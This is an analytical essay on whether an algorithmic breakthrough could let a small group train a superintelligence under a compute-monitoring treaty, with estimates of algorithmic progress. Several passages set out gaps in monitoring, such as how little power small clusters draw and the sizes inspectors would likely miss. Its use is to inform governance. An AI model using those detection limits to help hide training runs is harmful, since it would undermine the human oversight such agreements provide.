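# Whether algorithmic insight alone could let a small group build a rival superintelligence

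## The question, and how large a saving it requires

A superintelligence is an AI system substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, and some researchers want governments to ban attempts until one can be built safely. Most of their proposals depend on hardware, because developers train today's strongest AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can find chips and check how they are being used.

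These schemes have a known weak point. Inspectors who watch warehouses full of special machines would miss a new way of training AI that needs only a few ordinary ones. Such a discovery would be an algorithmic insight, a new idea about how to train or structure an AI system, as opposed to more chips, more data or a stolen model. Could such an insight alone let a small group build its own superintelligence? The answer depends partly on computer science, partly on how research groups work, and partly on arithmetic about how much less computing power the new method would have to use.

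### Training, and how to count it

Most leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that first learn to predict text. The network is a very long formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start at random values. Training software feeds in a stretch of text and compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual word. It then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After this has been repeated over trillions of words, the network can produce grammar, facts and much that looks like reasoning. This long first stage is called pretraining. Shorter runs afterwards, called post-training, shape particular skills and behaviour.

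All of this is arithmetic, so one can count it. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step such as the multiplication of two numbers, and compute is the total number of steps that a training run takes. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, in steps per second.) For an LLM there is a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits the training text into. For each parameter and token, training takes about two operations to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, or 38 followed by 24 zeros. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI systems, lists the same figure in a table. When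 a developer keeps the parameter count secret, Epoch calculates the compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run. If it can't do that, it infers the compute from the system's scores on standard tests, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Regulators would rather limit what a system can do, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. The paper instead uses compute as a stand-in, because it is known in advance and fairly easy to measure. But the compute needed to reach a given ability changes as methods improve. Researchers express the effect of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain: a method with a gain of 10 reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute.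 An insight that defeats hardware monitoring is a very large compute-equivalent gain that arrives without much warning.

### Why inspectors can watch chips

An idea can spread in a conversation, but AI chips come out of a narrow supply chain. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs, and two or three companies dominate the special memory. China's own emerging supply chain has not changed this much so far. A government that wants to know where new AI chips go therefore has only a few factories to monitor.

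The chips are also expensive and use a lot of power. Epoch AI estimates that the company xAI (now SpaceXAI) spent $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train its model Grok 4 in 2025. Sites that can do this are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project had covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites, by September 2026. It worked from satellite images and building permits, without any right to enter a building. More than half of the world's AI compute was outside the project's coverage, but an intelligence service has other sources.

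Smaller data centres are much harder to find, though. Scher and colleagues judge that those with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Differences in electricity use explain much of this. Under Epoch's assumptions for Grok 4 about cooling, networking and average load, sixteen H100s (the Nvidia chips usually used as the unit of AI hardware) would draw about 20 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. The largest AI data centres draw around a gigawatt, some 50,000 times as much.

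### The limits in one draft agreement

The document by Scher and colleagues is the most useful one to test against because it gives specific numbers. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They published the draft in November 2025, and a shorter account, MIRI's *Summary*, followed in May 2026. The draft describes a hypothetical coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries later join.

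The hardware rules centre on two training thresholds. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on the site. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft forbids training. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which the draft defines to include any further training of a system that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues added this ceiling because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those models are free to download and can't be recalled, so the ceiling limits how much people can improve them.

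Thresholds on training are of little use unless someone can detect the training, so the draft also limits chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is hardware as fast as one H100, which the draft sets at 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast connections link them, or if they work jointly on one task, so splitting a machine between two rooms would not avoid the limit. Signatories would have 120 days to bring existing clusters into monitored facilities. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the monitored site, where the coalition would continuously verify that nobody was using them for a forbidden run.

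Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and estimates that a single H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. But according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. If that continued for five years, 16 H100-equivalents would cost less than $70,000, although an agreement that also restrained chip design would presumably slow this decline.

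The limit on chips determines how long undeclared hardware would take to reach the limits on training. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. A forbidden run on undeclared hardware is therefore possible but slow. The 10^24 limit is slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10^24, and Scher and colleagues expect systems under it to be safe "given current algorithms". That expectation depends heavily on the condition about algorithms, so the draft also restricts some kinds of research, since better methods would reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous system.

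*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text with the same limits, presents its quantities only as guesses. It appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which comes from the same circle. A footnote in the draft adds that the limit of 16 H100s is twice what the book had called clearly safe.

### The argument, premise by premise

To get from "someone might have a clever idea" to "a small group builds a rival superintelligence", four things have to be true:

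1. There is a method of training that needs orders of magnitude less compute than the present ones.
2. A small group could find it.
3. The group could carry the method all the way to superintelligence on hardware that escapes monitoring.
4. It could do this before actors with far more compute, or despite them.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If each had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be one in sixteen. That figure is only an illustration, and the premises are not independent, because the size of the saving affects everything after it. If the saving were a millionfold, the group could easily hide, since it would need only a few home computers. (The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has described a scenario of roughly this kind, in which a small team finds a brain-like learning method.) A tenfold saving is much more plausible,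 and surely more people could find one, but it would leave the group far short of what large companies already do.

If there is a recipe for superintelligence that needs few chips, a laboratory with a million chips could just as well find it as someone in a basement. People often overlook this when they argue that a small group could build a rival. A group that did find the recipe first would still have to turn it into a working system, through experiments that fail and have to start over. Large developers spend heavily on this stage. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described such experiments as essential before a company commits to a long and expensive pretraining run. A small group would have to run its experiments on the same sixteen chips as its final run.

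What "before, or despite" means depends on whether an agreement is in force. Without one, the group is racing companies that have far more compute. Epoch estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than 90,000 times the draft agreement's limit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's total above 15 million in January 2026, and one Epoch AI analysis puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025. Together, these figures suggest that OpenAI had roughly two million H100-equivalents for research, training and serving customers.

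A working agreement would keep all those chips out of large training runs, which would hold back the competitors who might otherwise reach superintelligence first. The group would then need to stay hidden for long enough rather than outrun anyone. This makes the fourth premise easier to satisfy in one respect but harder in another, because states would be looking for this kind of group and the draft allows them to use force as a last resort.

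### What counts as insight alone

A small group could also acquire a dangerous system without any new idea about training, by stealing the file that contains a trained model's parameters. The group would then have the result of all the compute used to train it. The defence against such theft is computer security, which has nothing to do with how efficient training methods are.

Smuggled chips are a separate problem. A September 2026 analysis of trade statistics in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips crossing the border illegally. At roughly $31,000 per H100, the price implied by the draft agreement, that money would buy nearly 100,000 of them. Someone with that many chips could repeat a run the size of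 Grok 4's within half a year using existing methods, and the failure in monitoring would be at customs.

Distillation is easier to confuse with insight. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model can be very good for its price. But somebody else must first have paid to build the larger model. The low cost of a distilled model is therefore little evidence of what it would take to reach the same ability from scratch, and even less of what it would take to surpass the larger model.

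A borderline case is a group with a new idea about post-training that starts from an openly released model. The group would not have to steal anything, and the model could be strong. In October 2026 the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Under the optimistic assumptions above, sixteen H100s would reach the draft's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. The group would still need an insight, but a smaller one, because someone else would already have done the pretraining. In its pure form, the question is about a group that has public knowledge, public data and its own chips, but no large model to start from.

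### The size of the saving

For that pure case the required saving is a simple ratio. Let C be the compute of the run that the group wants to match, n its number of chips, p the peak speed of each, u the fraction of that speed the chips really achieve (the utilisation), and t the time in seconds. Then the compute-equivalent gain G that the new method must provide is

G = C / (n × p × u × t)

A group at the draft's limit would have 16 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so 40 per cent is a reasonable utilisation. At that rate, the group could perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year (3.15×10^7 seconds), which is twenty times the threshold for monitoring and a fifth of the threshold for prohibition.

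The obvious run to match is the largest on public record. In September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened forecasting on the first run of 10^27 FLOP, the largest was Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. A year later, Epoch AI's fact sheet still listed it as the largest known run. To repeat a run like Grok 4's in a year without exceeding the limit on chips, the group would need a method about 2,500 times as efficient as xAI's (5×10^26 divided by 2×10^23).

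Chip-hours provide a check that does not depend on FLOP. Epoch puts the Grok 4 run at 246 million H100-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran), which sixteen chips would take about 1,750 years to accumulate. The calculation above gives 2,500 years because it assumes the small group gets 40 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak, while Epoch's figures imply that xAI got about 57 per cent. At the rental prices Epoch used, around $2 per H100-hour, a year on sixteen chips costs about $280,000, compared with $490 million for the Grok 4 run. Epoch warns that its estimates for Grok 4 rest largely on public statements by xAI that were often vague, so the difference between 1,750 and 2,500 years is not reliable.

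The assumptions about the group matter more. The table below varies them and keeps Grok 4 as the target. Unless otherwise stated, the group runs 16 H100s for a year in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation.

| The group's situation | Compute it can muster (FLOP) | Saving it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2×10^23 | 2,500-fold |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilisation | 5×10^23 | 1,000-fold |
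| The same, for two years | 10^24 | 500-fold |
| Three months instead of a year | 5×10^22 | 10,000-fold |
| 8 H100s | 10^23 | 5,000-fold |
| 100 H100s | 1.25×10^24 | 400-fold |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.25×10^25 | 40-fold |
| One home PC, at a tenth to a third of an H100 | 1.25–4.2×10^21 | 120,000- to 400,000-fold |

Number format is the easiest thing to change. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second when it stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, with some loss of accuracy. This speeds up the group's run but doesn't make it any smaller for legal purposes, because the draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher.

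Time is harder to judge. Commercial developers appear unlikely to train a model for much longer than a year under current conditions, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Epoch estimated the longest sensible run from trends in algorithms, hardware and budgets. If a company spends three years on one run, a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods may finish first. A hidden group under a global halt would have much less reason to keep its run short, since the halt would also slow progress in chips and methods. It could in principle train for five years and would then need only a 500-fold saving, even at the slower, 16-bit rate. But it would have to stay secret for all five years and commit them to a method that nobody had tried at that scale.

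In practice, the saving a group needs depends most on the size of its cluster. The draft treaty sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, but says inspectors probably could not easily find clusters below 100 and might not easily find clusters of 1,000. A group willing to break the law might therefore use several hundred chips. With 100 chips it would need a 400-fold saving, and with 1,000 a 40-fold saving, compared with 2,500-fold at the legal limit. The safety of hardware monitoring therefore depends at least as much on the smallest cluster inspectors would actually find as on the treaty's limit.

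### A yardstick, and what it leaves out

A group that matched Grok 4 would still not have a superintelligence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's general index of capabilities in September 2026, and systems stronger than Grok 4 may well have taken more compute to train, though developers seldom disclose how much. Epoch finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held since Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, the largest training run at the end of 2026 would use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4's, and a small group would have to cut the compute required by a factor of about 25,000. A more cautious guess of 10^27 FLOP for the largest run gives a factor of 5,000.

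One can also choose a smaller target. By Epoch's estimate OpenAI trained GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, with 2.1×10^25 FLOP. On the starting assumptions the group could repeat that run with a saving of about 105-fold, and DeepSeek-V3's with one of 15-fold. (The owner of a large data centre needs no saving at all for this. In late 2025 Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of the day could get through more than twenty runs of GPT-4's size every month.)

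Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires, and none of these figures is an estimate of it. Scher and colleagues say the compute needed for dangerous capabilities in general is also unknown, and give this as a reason to set their thresholds low. Present methods might need a thousand times the compute used to train Grok 4, in which case the insight would have to reduce compute by a factor of millions. Present methods might also never produce superintelligence at any scale. A "saving" relative to LLM training would then have no meaning, and the question would be whether the new method needs more or less than 2×10^23 FLOP. The factor of 2,500 provides a fixed benchmark for comparing past efficiency gains, but it doesn't predict how large a gain will be enough.

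It also covers only training. Running the finished system takes further compute, about two operations per parameter for every token it produces. For a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, that is 8×10^11 FLOP per token, so sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could produce nearly 8,000 tokens a second. That may or may not be enough for a superintelligence that had to plan a long campaign against rivals with whole data centres. A method that reduces training compute by having the system search or think for longer afterwards would use up this capacity quickly.

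The calculation also overstates what the hardware can do, because running a model depends heavily on memory. Every chip has to hold part of the parameters and read them repeatedly, along with everything the system is currently working on. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on an Epoch index of how many requests AI chips can serve at once, gives an idea of how far serving capacity can differ from raw speed. In Epoch's model, one of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips has eight times the capacity of an H200, an improved version of the H100, for long autonomous tasks, although its lead in peak 8-bit speed is far smaller. When Epoch checked its model against a real system, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of the calculated throughput. The draft agreement measures clusters in operations per second, so a group that filled its allowance of 16 H100-equivalents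 with newer chips could run noticeably more copies of its system than one that bought H100s, and still comply with the law.

The small group would be able to run only a few copies of its superintelligence. If the parameters leaked, or if the owner of Colossus 2 independently found the same method, that site alone could run tens of thousands of times as many copies, however little compute the training had taken.

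## How fast training has become cheaper

To defeat hardware monitoring, a small group would have to cut the compute needed for training by as much in one step as the whole field of AI normally does over years. Published estimates of the field's rate of improvement range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have measured different things under the same name.

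### What the number measures

Suppose a developer uses 10^22 FLOP to train a model that answers 60 per cent of the questions in a test. A year later, a new training method reaches the same score with 2.5×10^21 FLOP, so it has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. A developer can use the new method to reach 60 per cent with less compute, or can use the full 10^22 FLOP and get the score that the old method would have reached with 4×10^22. Gains multiply if the changes don't interfere with each other, so cleaner training data that halved the compute requirement again would bring the total gain to 8.

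Researchers usually quote the gain per year. A threefold annual gain means the compute needed for a fixed result halves about every seven and a half months, and a tenfold gain means it halves in less than four.

There are several ways to estimate the rate. One is to collect many published models and fit a formula that predicts performance from compute and release date. Any improvement associated with a later date, at equal compute, counts as progress in methods. Another is to fix a score, find the cheapest model that had reached it by each date, and fit a trend line. The most direct way is to repeat an old result with today's methods and compare the costs, but people tend to do this only for results that have become cheap to reproduce.

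Poor data limit all of these measurements. Many compute figures are only estimates, and a test that is hard one year may be too easy to tell good models apart two years later. Some developers also tune their models to popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

### The older estimates

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, published an early measurement for image recognition. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the neural network that won the field's main contest in 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

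The usual reference for language models is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters and the amount of training text. They added terms that let the same parameters and text count for more in later years, and fitted the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of error halved about every eight months, which is a nearly threefold reduction each year. The uncertainty was large, and with updated data the interval for the halving time ran from 2 to 22 months, or from a 64-fold to a 1.5-fold reduction each year.

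People often quote a total of about 22,000-fold for those eleven years, which matches a halving every nine months. A halving every eight months would give more than 90,000-fold, so small differences in the rate make the long-run totals very unreliable.

A single test is a poor basis for a long trend, because new models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They assumed that capability C depends on training compute F in this way:

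C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods and data. Only three model families had enough published information, and these were generations of Meta's Llama with four models each. On average k was 0.168 and Δb was 0.297, which implies that reaching the same capability took about exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times less compute each year.

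The sixfold figure therefore depends heavily on twelve models from one company. A modest error in k changes the answer a lot because k is inside an exponential. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold annual gain, and Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. Across the three families, the values run from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

### Sixtyfold a year?

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the well-known estimates. Its author, Aaron Scher, who also led the work on the draft agreement, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten tests. For each of a dozen levels on the index, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the required compute fell. The median across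 levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was nearly 60-fold.

A comparison of two Alibaba models makes the result easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it, although Alibaba used only about a tenth as much compute to train the newer model. But the estimates for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

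A critic objected that the result came from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. A trend that starts from an inefficient model exaggerates the efficiency gains of later ones. Something like this did happen at one capability level, which Grok 3 was the first to reach and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less compute. That difference did not come from a much better training method discovered during the week. When Scher removed both models and reran the numbers, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause.

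There are other objections to the estimate. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and many do more reasoning before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to use. The index also contains many tasks that nobody was training for in 2023. MIRI expects an overall fall of 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The critic's forecast for the cheapest model at one high score implied a fall of about 13-fold, so the two disagreed less than their argument suggested. If the median is the better guide, as the critic thought, 60-fold is a poor headline figure for this evidence.

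### Estimates from 2026

Later estimates have mostly been lower. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted a formula to the scores of 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Unlike earlier formulas, theirs allowed for some developers being better than others. They estimated that the whole field shared 7.5-fold progress between the first and last parts of this period. This averages about 3.5-fold a year over the roughly twenty months between the midpoints of those parts. The annual average is artificial, though, because practically all of the estimated gain had appeared by the middle of the period. The analysis also leaves out models trained to reason at length, which appeared towards the end of the period.

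*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest score a developer could expect from a given pretraining budget. It draws on about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, estimating the limit from older models and checking it against newer ones. On four of six tests, the old limit held to within 2 per cent, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. If methods had been improving tenfold a year on all kinds of task, newer models should have exceeded the old limits on nearly every test, unless those limits were already close to a perfect score.

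The most recent estimate, from October 2026, is 2.5-fold a year (0.92 on a logarithmic scale). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four earlier results to get it. The estimate is based mainly on the falling cost of running models, because the study was about AI systems that do research, not about training new ones. It is therefore not directly comparable to the other figures.

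In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho noted that one of his own papers had assumed all developers at any given date were equally skilled. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, had argued that without this assumption the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but his best guess for the growth rate was still tenfold a year, well above most of the measurements. His estimate included post-training, which the published estimates largely miss because developers disclose so little about it.

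| Estimate | What stays fixed | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Prediction error, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on 38 tests | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Index score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2–200 (around a guess of 20) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score, 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold (converted) | none for the annual rate |
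| Epoch AI (Ho's own guess) | Capability, with post-training | 10-fold | 2–50 |
| Tadepalli | Task performance, mainly cost of use | 2.5-fold | 1.5–7.5 |

Policy documents use different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year, based on one source from 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3- to 60-fold. A planner using the first range would expect a training threshold to last several times longer than a planner using the top of the second would.

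### Catching up and going further

Most of these figures describe catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a level that some system has already reached. Frontier progress is how much better methods improve the best systems, apart from the growth in their compute. Nobody has measured this directly, because that would have required someone in 2012 to spend today's budgets on the methods of 2012.

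Catching up is easier than going first, for reasons that have little to do with ingenuity. The first developer has shown that the result is possible, and perhaps roughly how to get it. Later developers can train on the first system's outputs, and they can work on making a small model efficient while the leader is still trying to get a large one to work.

Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. The 50-fold figure leaves out most of the compute behind its endpoint, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, because Nvidia made that model by cutting down a larger one. But at the top of the range, the compute of the best model grew about 5,000-fold, enough to account for the entire rise in the best score. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent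 of performance at the frontier to scale.

The 5,000 figure is probably too high. It relies on an unofficial estimate of around 4×10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch's figure for Grok 4. The general pattern held when the models with unofficial estimates were left out.

Catch-up progress is the relevant rate for a small group that wants to repeat something a large company did two years ago, and it is fast. The group can wait while other people publish better methods, so it needs less insight of its own every year. A group that wants to build the first superintelligence gets much less help, because catch-up progress towards superintelligence can't begin until somebody has built one. A sixtyfold annual fall in the cost of matching Grok 3 is therefore a poor guide to what that group would have to spend.

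### Where the savings come from

In his review for Epoch AI, Ho describes a puzzle about his own guess that training methods become ten times more efficient each year. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 almost six years later. At that rate, methods should have become about a million times more efficient in between. But the two models have fairly similar designs, and it is hard to see how the changes to the network could account for a gain anywhere near that large.

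Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to account for the total by sorting improvements into categories. The category closest to "algorithmic insight" is the learning algorithm itself, meaning the structure of the network and the rule for adjusting its parameters. The main advance here was the Transformer, the 2017 design on which nearly all LLMs depend. Another came in 2022, when researchers realised that they had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Byrnes puts the other gains in this category since 2018 at less than tenfold combined, or about 30 per cent a year.

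Byrnes reaches his tenfold estimate by combining several smaller ones. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might give a two- or threefold gain. In experiments, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that five smaller changes had a combined effect of less than 1.5-fold. Byrnes allows another factor of two for everything Gundlach's team did not test. A commenter thought this far too low and listed more than a dozen newer techniques from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot, including an improved way of adjusting parameters that might give a twofold gain by itself. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that their study deliberately stopped at mid-2023 and that some of the later techniques were important. Byrnes presents the tenfold figure as a rough guess, which he had raised from an earlier range of three- to fivefold after such comments.

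Hardware-specific optimisation also makes training cheaper, without changing the number of operations in the run. Engineers rewrite programs so that chips spend less time waiting for data, or they store numbers in fewer bits. A program called FlashAttention, which reorganises how the chip uses its memory, made some training runs three times as fast. These gains are limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. A careless first version may leave room for a 20-fold improvement, but later gains will be much smaller.

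Data may well matter most. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter those pages heavily, pay experts to write new material, and have existing models generate more. Post-training has changed even more, and much of its effect can't be measured as a gain in efficiency, because it gave models abilities that no affordable amount of pretraining had given them. Where a comparison is possible, the gains look large. Epoch AI's page *AI software progress* describes models trained to reason step by step as an improvement as big as the Transformer, at least on some tests. In Ho's review, the early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science.

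These categories overlap. A program that selects the best web pages for training could count as an advance in data or in algorithms, though several people who commented on Byrnes's essay would call it an algorithm. For a small group, the label matters less than whether the improvement is public. The group could download a well-filtered collection of text for free, but it couldn't easily get answers that a large company had paid thousands of experts to write.

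### The GPT-2 that costs $73

Nanochat, a small program for training language models, provides one of the clearest examples of repeating an old result for less money. Its creator, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, calculates that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week at $8 per chip-hour. Seven years later, a model trained with nanochat on eight H100 chips matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours, for $73, or about one six-hundredth of the cost.

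Byrnes suggests the following breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Hardware-specific optimisation | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Product | 600 |

The 6 comes from Epoch's figure of a 30 per cent annual improvement in computation per dollar, compounded over seven years. The other factors are his guesses, chosen to give the right product, and he says he did not check them in detail. The large share he gives to data is plausible. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat is trained on a much more carefully selected collection of educational pages, and the tasks used for the comparison favour models trained on such material.

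A 600-fold fall in seven years is a halving about every nine months. This is close to the eight months that Ho and Besiroglu's team found, but their figure leaves out cheaper hardware and this one includes it. Without the hardware, the saving is 100-fold. Counting operations means also removing the optimisation factor, which only makes the same operations run faster. The remaining factors give 5 × 8 = 40, or about 1.7-fold a year, the same rate that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition. The learning algorithms alone, the factor of 5, would account for only 26 per cent a year.

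This is a single case, and the model is weak by present standards, but someone actually trained it and reported the cost, so the evidence doesn't depend on secret compute figures. "600 times cheaper" is true, but it can mislead in an argument about insight because part of the saving came from better chips. A group with sixteen H100s can't count that part again, because the calculation of what it needs already starts from those chips.

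### Amodei's fourfold

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", many small (about 1.2-fold), some medium-sized (twofold) and occasionally a very large one (tenfold). His former team at OpenAI had put the rate of improvement at 1.68-fold a year in 2020. He thought it had sped up since and guessed that it was now "maybe ~4x/year".

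Byrnes finds this hard to believe. Amodei had worked on Transformer-based models for at least seven years, and a fourfold gain each year for seven years comes to about 16,000-fold. Even on a more cautious reading, Byrnes thinks Amodei's claim implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold, whereas Byrnes's own estimate for learning algorithms is less than tenfold. He suspects that double counting explains part of the difference. For example, a company might keep its chips in use 60 per cent of the time, then buy more chips and find that the larger network brings this down to 40 per cent. Its engineers then get it back to 60. If the company records this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency and also records the new chips as growth in compute, it has counted the same improvement twice.

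The published figures on chip use fit this suspicion fairly well. A commenter collected them for large training runs between 2019 and 2025, and they range from 30 to 55 per cent with no clear upward trend. Engineers' improvements mostly offset the losses that come with larger clusters. The commenter offered the figures as a criticism of an earlier version of the essay, which allowed for a large gain from optimisation, and Byrnes included them in his revision.

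The best reply is that Amodei was guessing at the rate in 2025 and did not claim that it had applied since 2018, so multiplying it over seven years may be unfair. Companies have many more researchers than they did in 2018, and their own models now help with the work. Byrnes changed his wording but doubted that progress had sped up much, since the easiest improvements should have come first. Another commenter argued that training with human feedback and training for reasoning ought to count, because they let a small model do what used to take a large one. That is reasonable as a general point about efficiency, but it doesn't justify the fourfold figure, because Amodei discusses reasoning separately in the same essay, as a paradigm shift.

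The commenter who gave the figures on chip use also pointed to a case where methods seemed to matter a great deal. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two families of open models from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of everyday reasoning. But DeepMind also trained Gopher on about twenty times as much text from books as the open models' training collection contained, so data could explain the difference just as well.

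Amodei's wording may settle part of the dispute. Just before he gives his fourfold figure, he complains that the 2020 figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account". If he meant the new number to include them, he made no mistake, and it would be wrong to multiply that number by the growth in chips. He also knows results that Anthropic has never published, while Byrnes says he has no experience of training LLMs. But gains from keeping an ever larger cluster busy don't help people with sixteen chips, so the narrower accounting is the better guide to what a small group could use.

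### Many small steps and one large one

An annual rate doesn't show whether progress came from many small improvements or a few large ones. A group at the draft agreement's limit would need a 2,500-fold saving, which could come from 43 of Amodei's small multipliers, 12 of the medium ones, or 4 of the very large ones, and the long-run trend would look much the same in each case. Researchers also don't observe progress in methods directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that they usually treat it as the improvement left over after accounting for growth in compute, just as economists treat productivity growth. This remainder also includes errors in the compute estimates and the benefits of an old discovery that helps more as training runs grow.

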